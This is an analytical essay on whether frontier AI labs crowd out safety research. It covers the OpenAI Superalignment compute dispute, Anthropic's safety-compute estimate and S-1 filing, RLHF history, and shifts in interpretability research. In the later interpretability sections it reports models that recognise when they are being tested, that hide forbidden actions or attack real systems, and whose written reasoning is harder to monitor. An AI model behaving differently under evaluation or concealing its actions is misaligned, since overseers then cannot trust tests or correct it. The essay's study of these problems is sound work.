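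Neither side mentions a shortage of compute, so the dispute is weak evidence on whether scaling crowds out safety research. It is more relevant to release checks, which are less reliable if the people who run them are afraid to report bad results. The checks would then appear to measure safety, but staff would have a reason to make the results look better than they were.

### Why the team went short

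The team had experiments it wanted to run, so a shortage of projects probably does not explain why OpenAI refused its requests for compute. Twenty-five people might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's compute well, but OpenAI was refusing their requests when they had far less than that. Its leaders may have thought the proposed experiments were weak, and no outsider has seen the requests.

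Spillovers could have contributed to the broken promise. OpenAI planned to share the team's results widely and considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of the work. But it knew this when it made the promise, and it also knew that the results would be slow and hard to forecast. Either factor could explain the broken promise only if OpenAI underestimated what it would have to give up or never meant to provide that much compute. A promise can bring good publicity and new recruits immediately, but the company has to set aside the compute again in every quarterly budget.

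The timing offers some evidence that internal conflict contributed to the team's trouble getting compute. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, and that it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The research was no harder to measure in December than in October, so measurability alone can't explain the change. Another source said the team had trouble from the start, and if so, the conflict can't explain all of it.

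The two causes may have worked together. A team needs a powerful advocate more when it can't show a forecast of its results. If the value of the Superalignment team's work was a matter of opinion, losing its most influential supporter would have hurt it more.

Leike's remark about "shiny products" points to competition as an explanation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that consistent returns to scaling led OpenAI to concentrate its research on "a small number of very scalable directions". This is the best direct evidence that predictable returns influenced a lab's research choices. But Pachocki also says OpenAI made this choice because it seemed the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what the technology would do. His account therefore supports both explanations, competition and predictable returns, because OpenAI relied on those returns to decide how to compete.

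Pachocki's essay also gives evidence against a general dislike of uncertain research at OpenAI, because the company was willing to fund at least one uncertain project in capability research. By mid-2023 it was running RLSlow, which aimed to train models to reason through problems before answering and later led to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, RLSlow produced its first convincing results around the time OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, and from then on the company's leaders had reason to expect that more compute would improve it. The amount of compute the project received before then is not public.

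OpenAI may also have had good reasons for spending less on a separate team. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that the company would do more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. If that is right, researchers may learn more by working on each new model than by trying to solve alignment years ahead. But managers would also prefer fast feedback if the argument about measurability is correct, and they could sincerely believe that they are choosing the better research.

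The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated other teams' requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources described only the requests from their own side. If OpenAI refused uncertain capability projects as often as it refused the Superalignment team, that would suggest a preference for predictable work, whether on safety or capabilities. If it approved capability projects that were just as uncertain, then competition, spillovers or the quarrel with Sutskever would be a better explanation.

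## Anthropic's accounts and the share that goes to safety

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI has not published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. In October, Anthropic filed accounts for its planned stock-market listing, which can be used to convert the 6 percent figure into a rough sum of money.

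### One week in July

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on labs to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic chose the measurement to help outsiders follow the pace of AI development, not to find out whether safety research gets less than it should.

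Any estimate of safety's share of research compute depends on how the lab labels each job it runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a lab's disclosure might look like, in which capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research takes 4 percent, and monitors that check for misuse take another 4 percent. If all the other research is safety research, safety's share of research compute is about 6 percent (4 out of 68). If the monitors count as safety research too, the share is about 11 percent (8 out of 72).

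Dean and Larsen would label a project as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain the reason for such a strict rule. They want a limit on capability research that labs can't evade by renaming projects, so they would rather mislabel harmless work as capability research than mislabel capability research as harmless. This makes sense for a limit, but it would make safety's share look smaller than it is. A lab that wants to appear responsible has a reason to count capability research as safety work instead.

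A single week may also be unusual. Suppose a lab uses 70 of its 100 units of compute for research, and 4.2 of those 70, or 6 percent, go to safety. If the lab moves 20 units from other research to customers for a product launch, safety's share of research compute rises to 8.4 percent, though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

The figure is still useful as a rough guide. Even if the labels missed half of Anthropic's safety work, the true share that week would have been only about 12 percent. But a figure for one week can't show whether safety research's share has been shrinking. It also doesn't separate exploratory research from release checks.

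Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what such access allows. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator could probably confirm the share that goes to safety without revealing such information, though readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement about the labels.

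### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States, on 26 October. Gan concludes from the company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That share is not all research, since it also includes running models for free users and for Anthropic's own staff.

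EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion. Of that cost, 73 percent is about $6.5 billion. If all of the $6.5 billion was for research compute, and if safety's share in July was typical of the half-year, safety research used about $390 million of compute, which is 4.4 percent of the total compute and infrastructure cost and 2.4 percent of revenue. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the $6.5 billion went to free users and internal use.

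Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, given earlier, imply that about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers. The methods differ, but the two figures together suggest that customers' share has fallen while the total has grown. This counts against the simplest version of the argument about predictable returns, because serving more paying customers is about the most predictable use of compute a lab has. Anthropic says demand has exceeded its capacity, yet it uses most of its compute for other things, so its managers accept slower and less certain returns when the result may be a better model. Much of the research done with that compute could still consist of scaling known methods, whose results are easier to forecast.

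### Commitments and priorities

Anthropic has already promised to buy far more compute than it now uses. Forlini reports a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in deals starting in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini also describes $125.2 billion in data centre lease payments and deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Adding the leases and the SpaceX deals to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may explain the difference, unless some of the deals overlap.

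These contracts do not determine what Anthropic will use the compute for, so safety research could in principle receive any share of it. But Anthropic has to pay for all of it, and $800 billion is about 25 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. The company is counting on very fast growth, and managers who have to produce that growth have good reason to favour research they expect to raise revenue soon.

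Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131 billion, more than 300 times the estimated cost of safety compute in the first half of the year. Chips are scarcer, so a larger safety budget would mostly mean taking chips from another team. Investors would still see the cost. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. At the rate estimated above, safety compute cost nearly half that much over the same nine months.

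In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic makes automating AI research the core of its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. An investor would therefore have little reason to expect Anthropic to delay a profitable model for long while its rivals kept going. Anthropic may be more willing to bear those costs than the filing suggests, though, because its lawyers and bankers wrote the document for investors.

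Anthropic has been speeding up AI development even while Amodei calls for a slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Anthropic might answer that it can't safely stop alone. It wrote that it would expect its measurements to change if labs coordinated on a slower pace.

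If this applies to safety's share of compute, the 6 percent partly reflects what rivals are doing. That would support competition as an explanation. Better ways to measure the results of safety research would not remove this part of the problem.

### Who could protect safety spending

As of 5 November, Anthropic had not listed its shares, but Chan and Huamani reported that it planned to do so later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Bernstein's study of earlier listings suggests that going public could push Anthropic's own researchers towards projects that are less likely to fail. On the opening pages of its registration statement, Anthropic describes several arrangements that limit the influence of outside investors.

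| | Power or duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | The duty to balance these interests sets no minimum for safety spending |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors | Has no vote on other matters put to stockholders |
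| Seven co-founders | Will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors | Do not elect the Trust's directors |
| Other employees | Will receive a special class of shares | Can vote these shares only on certain limited matters |

The Trust is meant to be an independent group with no financial stake in Anthropic and with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its members could protect safety research by electing directors who care about it, and those directors could instruct the managers who divide the compute. But Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right, safety research will probably depend mainly on what the founders want for as long as they stay.

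The founders' votes protect against impatient investors because outside stockholders can't outvote the founders on general matters. A few bad quarters therefore need not force a change of policy. Bernstein's comparison of chief executives with more and less protection from investors supports this.

The public benefit duty could help with spillovers, because it gives the board a legal reason to consider people who are not customers or stockholders. Anthropic's directors may count the full value of a safety project, 2.0 in the earlier invented example, even if the lab would capture only 0.6. But the duty only requires them to balance competing interests, so they could also give revenue most of the weight and still argue that they had complied.

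None of these arrangements makes rivals slow down or shows directors which safety projects work. A trustee who wanted to double safety's share could not point to a scaling law to show that the money would be well spent. If the managers sincerely disagreed, the directors would have to choose between two opinions. The directors could at least ask for regular reports on how much compute safety teams requested and received.

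### Other labs

Outsiders comparing Anthropic with other labs have to rely on research compute, staff and publications. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that research and development took about 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and that training took about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The estimates don't separate out the compute used for safety. If OpenAI had spent 6 percent of its $5 billion research budget on safety, that would have been $300 million, but it has never published the actual share.

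Estimates of chip numbers have the same limitation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Around 16 million were operating worldwide. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's total.

Staff counts do separate safety from other work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) compares the number of people working on safety with the size of the labs. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI has about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. By this measure, OpenAI employs more safety staff than Anthropic and DeepMind combined, even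 though it broke up its Superalignment team.

That ranking may reflect job titles more than safety. Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work. Kokotajlo's much lower estimate for OpenAI in 2024, about 16 people, covered only work on long-term risks. OpenAI has hired many people since then, but a team that blocks harmful requests to ChatGPT would probably be included in a broad count and not in Kokotajlo's.

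The 3.4 percent is also a share of all employees, including those in sales, law and administration. If 4,000 of the 11,000 did research, the same 373 people would be about 9 percent of research staff. A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out engineers who spend part of the week on safety. This omission matters most in a lab that spreads safety work across many teams.

Publications are easy to count, but they can overstate the share of a lab's research that goes to safety. Labs keep most of their work on frontier models secret because publishing it would help rivals, and they have less reason to hide safety research. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 capability projects and publishes 5 percent of them, and completes 100 safety projects and publishes half. Each kind of research then produces 50 papers, so safety makes up half of the publications but only about 9 percent of the projects.

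Safety's share of papers is also hard to compare between labs. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which lowers its share. Anthropic posts much of its alignment research on a separate website, so a count that covers only its main research page would miss it. A change in what a lab publishes can also be mistaken for a change in what it studies.

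### Work that needs people more than chips

Compute is a poor measure of research that mainly needs people. Someone has to work out what a dangerous model might do, design a test for it, and judge whether behaviour in the test would carry over to ordinary use. These tasks can take months and use very little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a limit on capability research, but measuring safety research the same way would leave out most theoretical work on alignment.

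Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how the two inputs combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each input is useful only with the other, because progress comes from researchers using chips to test ideas. Doubling compute alone multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If a lab can buy both at fixed prices, the formula implies that it gets the most progress by spending 55 percent of its budget on labour and 45 percent on compute.

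The formula describes progress in AI software, and safety research may need a different mix of labour and compute. Suppose the exponents for safety research are 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. A hypothetical lab spends 100 on capability research and 20 on safety research, and splits each budget optimally between labour and compute. It also publishes ten capability papers and ten safety papers.

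| | Capability | Safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 45 | 4 | 8% |
| Spending on staff | 55 | 16 | 23% |
| All research spending | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Papers published | 10 | 10 | 50% |

An outsider who saw only one of these shares could think the lab neglects safety or is devoted to it, depending on which one they saw. In this example, doubling the compute for safety without hiring anyone would speed up safety research by only about 15 percent. A small share of compute for safety can therefore be sensible, and increasing it may help less than expected.

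It is unclear how well this describes Anthropic. Some safety experiments require training or running large models many times, and researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips by working harder. A low share of compute for safety is more worrying if safety researchers are waiting for chips than if they have all they can use.

AI agents also make the comparison harder, because Tadepalli's formula counts their work as labour even though they run on chips. If a lab had an agent run a safety test that a person used to run, safety's share of compute would rise even if the lab did no more safety research. Capability teams also use agents, so the share could move in either direction as agents take over more of the work.

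### Figures that would show crowding out

Outsiders would need figures over time to detect crowding out, and safety's total share would not be enough. The next table shows how an invented lab might divide its research compute before and after a change, such as a rival releasing a better model. The middle column shows the division if managers respond by favouring results they can forecast, and the last column shows it if they favour whatever helps them compete.

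| Share of research compute | Before | More preference for predictable results | More pressure to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling known methods | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| Exploratory capability research | 30% | 20% | 32% |
| Release checks | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Exploratory safety research | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| All safety work | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Exploratory safety research loses half its share both when managers prefer predictable results and when the lab is under competitive pressure. When managers prefer predictable results, the total share for safety does not change, because release checks gain what exploratory safety research loses. Exploratory capability research also shrinks in that case, but it grows slightly under competitive pressure. A lab would have to report all four kinds of research separately to show the difference, even though the boundaries between them are blurred.

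The share of compute that goes to safety can fall even when the amount doesn't. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If that figure covers the same costs as the $8.945 billion reported for the half-year, compute cost about $3.3 billion in the first quarter, and spending rose by about two-thirds from one quarter to the next. If total research compute grew at that rate while safety compute stayed the same, a safety share of 10 percent would have fallen to 6 percent. Whether this counted as crowding out would depend on whether safety researchers had asked for more compute.

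Records of compute requests would therefore be especially useful. A lab could report how much compute researchers requested for each kind of project, how much they received and how long they waited. If safety teams received nearly everything they requested, their small share of compute would suggest a shortage of projects or people. But teams that expect a refusal may stop asking, so an evaluator would also need to interview researchers about experiments they never proposed.

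Dean and Larsen propose a way to collect some of this information. A lab would log the owner, code, chips and hours of every research job, and publish how it allocated its compute every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use, and an outside auditor would check the report. The plan combines all non-capability research into one category, so it would need finer divisions to show whether exploratory safety research was shrinking.

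It would also need to be more accurate. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. That may be enough to check whether a lab has cut capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent, as in their example. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than the entire share Anthropic appears to spend on safety. Detecting a fall in safety's share from 6 to 4 percent would require better labels for a small number of projects.

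Sudden changes in the supply of compute would offer the clearest evidence. If a data centre opened months late, a lab would have to cut approved projects, and its records would show which lost their chips first. Safety and capability projects of similar size would make a fair comparison, especially if their teams had been equally unsure of the results. If the lab repeatedly cut the uncertain projects of both kinds, it would be favouring predictable research. If it cut only the safety projects, competition or spillovers would be more likely causes.

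## Human feedback and interpretability: two kinds of safety research

Labs don't publish which projects lose access to chips first, but the history of two safety programmes gives some idea of what labs will fund. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment research and became a standard part of commercial models. Interpretability has produced much less that labs can sell. A common objection to the crowding-out argument is that labs will fund safety research anyway because safer products sell better, and comparing the two programmes helps test this.

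### Training a model on human judgements

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may respond with a list of similar requests, because such lists are common on the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They turned the company's GPT-3 model into a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps.

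1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 other requests, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The model answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

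The reward model turns scores into a prediction of what people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88 percent. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers without further human work. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the last step also penalises the language model for moving too far from the answers it learned to imitate. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

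Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent as much compute as training GPT-3 in the first place. In 2022, alignment research therefore did far more to please users, for the same amount of compute, than making the model bigger.

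InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3. It produced fewer toxic answers when told to use respectful language, but was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to use toxic language. The training had mainly taught it to do what users asked, which is only part of what alignment researchers want.

### From alignment research to product

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in early 2022 and used almost the same method for ChatGPT later that year. Other labs followed. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models (Touvron, Martin et al., *Llama 2*, 2023). Reinforcement learning has since become one of the largest uses of training compute, although much of it now rewards correct answers in mathematics and coding instead of human approval. No lab has published how much of this spending it counts as alignment.

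This history weakens the idea that spillovers alone keep labs from funding safety research. OpenAI published its method and competitors copied it, but the company still gained enough from better products to justify the cost of the research.

Jan Leike worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and then led the company's Superalignment team, which had trouble getting chips. The InstructGPT researchers could show within days that users liked the result, while the Superalignment team could not show that its methods would control a superintelligence. The projects differed in other ways, including cost and the internal conflict at OpenAI, so the comparison is consistent with the argument about measurability but doesn't prove it.

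### When competition pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, explains how a market can reward safety work like InstructGPT. In Tsoy's model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes an accident, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and then compete for customers.

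The cost to a firm of each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The firm collects k examples for its own safety training and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, gives the provider's examples less weight because they are less relevant to the firm's business. β is how quickly accidents fall as training data grow, b is how much the remaining accidents cost, and a is the cost left after perfect training. The formula has the same form as a scaling law, and Tsoy cites Hoffmann and colleagues to support it.

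A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, though they add nothing to the industry's total. Competing firms therefore do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented market in which β is 1 and the products are partial substitutes. All figures are relative to the level of safety training that two competing firms would choose.

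| Number of firms | What each firm chooses | Best for joint profit | Best for firms and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, each does twice as much safety work as would be best for their joint profit. But each does a third less than it would with only one rival, because it sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. Competition therefore raises each firm's safety spending compared with a cartel, but can lower it compared with a market that has fewer firms. The last column leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level for society could be higher.

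The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it receives half the gain and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. In this case the firms make up the shortfall with their own training, so products are no less safe, but safety costs more than it needs to. If the firms did no training themselves, the shortfall would make products less safe. The firms might be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they can't arrange this when each negotiates its fees separately.

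Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors that follow a scaling law. This limits what we can conclude from the model about crowding out, because it assumes that a firm knows how much each additional example of safety training will save. Exploratory safety research has no such forecast. Tsoy's model also assumes that the firm whose chatbot fails bears the cost, whereas the race model described earlier, in which more competitors meant less safety, is about a catastrophe that hits everyone. A lab could easily face both situations, and spend generously on preventing embarrassing answers while neglecting rarer and worse dangers.

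### Failures that customers rarely see

Even when a failure would hurt customers, competition encourages safety only if customers can tell which product is safer. Suppose one model fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks and a competitor's fails once in 100,000. A customer who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no serious failure with the first model and a 99 percent chance with the second. Most customers would notice no difference, although the second model is ten times safer. They would notice within a day or two if one model completed 70 percent of their tasks and the other only 60 percent.

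When a model can't do something, the customer can try a competitor's. But after a rare and serious failure, the customer learns very little about whether a competitor's model is safer by trying it a few times. The customer may use less AI of any kind, in which case the lab responsible for the failure bears only part of the lost business.

Needless refusals are an exception. Labs have a good commercial reason to study how a model can refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, because a model that refuses a harmless request is as useless to a customer as one that can't carry it out.

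### The hope for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued for research whose main benefit would come later. Developers don't program a model's behaviour line by line, so they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Amodei hoped researchers could eventually examine a model much as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scan, and find a tendency to deceive even if the model behaved well in every test.

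A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers had made some progress in separating them with sparse autoencoders. These additional models break down a language model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

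In an audit like those described earlier, some of the teams that found a planted flaw used interpretability tools. Amodei conceded that a gap remained between such results and practical use.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei expected reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it did, the tools needed to diagnose it would probably come too late. Amodei concluded that the field needed more people and money, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to contribute more.

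In the essay, Amodei also made a commercial case for interpretability. Some industries have to explain their decisions. American mortgage lenders, for example, may be unable to use a model whose decisions can't be explained. Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain an advantage in such markets, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. This suggests that he did not expect safety concerns alone to persuade them.

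### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. The team would choose more practical problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which should indicate progress on a larger problem. One such task is discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

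The team said that ambitious interpretability work, including its own, had made disappointing progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant for understanding the model.

The team learned more by trying to use the features. It had expected a classifier built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing selected knowledge from a model. They still worked well for finding things nobody had thought to look for, so the team lowered their priority but did not abandon them.

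This episode complicates the idea that measurable work displaced unmeasurable work. The ambitious programme already had a precise measure, which had encouraged researchers to keep improving something of uncertain value. The team replaced that measure with others closer to its goals.

Its main example of practical work comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction in that activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the direction while the model was running, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They didn't need to understand the whole model to do this, and sparse autoencoders worked no better.

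### Anthropic's team follows

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

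Lindsey's reasons mostly concern new problems. Safety staff often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, staff will need tools that examine a model's internal activity directly.

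Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help. Anthropic would probably have wanted more interpretability work even if its managers had no preference for quick results.

Anthropic has developed new methods while pursuing practical aims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but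 didn't say so.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the method can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a description back to the activity behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which reduces this worry for those cases but not for new ones.

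### Bias or sound learning

Researchers might drop a slow programme because they prefer quick results or because it is failing, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. A few disappointing years should count more against a programme the earlier a successful one would show results.

Five disappointing years are weaker evidence against a research programme if successful programmes often look disappointing at that stage too. Suppose a programme starts with a 30 percent chance of eventually working, and a hopeless programme would have a 95 percent chance of looking disappointing after five years. If a successful one would have a 60 percent chance of looking disappointing by then, five bad years should lower the programme's chance of working from 30 to 21 percent. If a successful one would have only a 20 percent chance of looking disappointing, the programme's chance should fall to 8 percent.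 Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for interpretability. Google DeepMind accepts that more time and money might still achieve the ambitious goals.

The team also made this choice because powerful AI may arrive within two to five years. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the dangerous models arrive, research that takes one year has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time, and research that takes six years has a 26 percent chance. The slower project would have to be about three times as valuable, if finished in time, to be an equally good choice. This preference for faster research differs from an investor's impatience for early profits, because late research would also be useless to the people it was meant to protect.

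Some of the team's advice could still produce the bias March described. The team suggests limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to confirm what the researchers think they have found. It advises moving on if they can't find one. The project itself can take longer, but researchers would probably drop an idea that is too new for anyone to know how to test. By comparison, the Hughes biologists' advantage took four or five years to appear.

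In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be used, and that even Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, so researchers should usually prefer them if they can make AI safe enough. Results from either kind of research are unlikely to settle this disagreement easily, because a better monitor will not impress people who think alignment requires a new theory of intelligence, and those who expect monitors to be sufficient have little reason to wait for one.

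Google DeepMind's change looks more like learning than bias. The team made predictions, tested them and reported that several were wrong. But this account comes from the people who made the decision, and their new standard favours practical work. They now judge ambitious research by how it performs on practical tasks, where it might fail for years even if it would eventually succeed.

Work on ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand whole models, continues. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neural networks mix unrelated concepts together. In newer versions of an image model, Cammarata found that ordinary design improvements had made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that the same holds for large language models. If so, researchers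 may have given up too early on understanding whole models.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, the interpretability start-up where Cammarata works, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A lab may therefore let outsiders take the early risk and pay for the work once it looks promising, much as the listed companies in Bernstein's study acquired patents by buying other firms.

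### Competition inside the safety budget

These changes, along with OpenAI's growing release checks, make it more plausible that practical work is crowding out exploratory work within safety budgets.

The evidence doesn't yet show that exploratory work has lost people or chips, because neither interpretability team published how many it had assigned to each kind of work before and after the change. Exploratory work loses researchers if a team moves them to practical work, but not if the team hires extra people for the practical work.

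Practical successes can also help teams win support for exploratory research. A manager who has seen an interpretability tool solve a problem before a release may trust the team with a longer project. Human feedback training might have built similar trust in alignment research at OpenAI, but the Superalignment team's troubles suggest that such trust is limited.

### Benchmarks that reward scaling

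A shift towards measurable safety work is less useful if the measures mainly track something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined each model's scores on general capability benchmarks into a single score, then measured how closely it correlated with safety benchmark results across many models.

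Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, even when nobody had tried to improve those qualities separately. The correlation was much weaker for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to be less safe. Ren and colleagues warned that labs could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

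This matters for budgets because a lab that judged safety research by a benchmark of this kind could find that scaling raised the score more than its safety research did. Suppose a new model scores 6 points higher on such a benchmark, and its greater capability alone would be expected to add 5. The safety team then contributed about 1 point, and a manager who credited it with all 6 would badly overestimate its work. A manager who noticed that scaling produced most of the gain might reasonably give the next chips to scaling.

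Safety research is most needed on problems that scaling will not solve, and a benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability is a poor guide to which problems those are. Such a benchmark can still be useful, because users benefit from a more truthful model whether the improvement came from safety research or from scaling. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, so it could disappear once labs start training specifically for what the benchmark measures.

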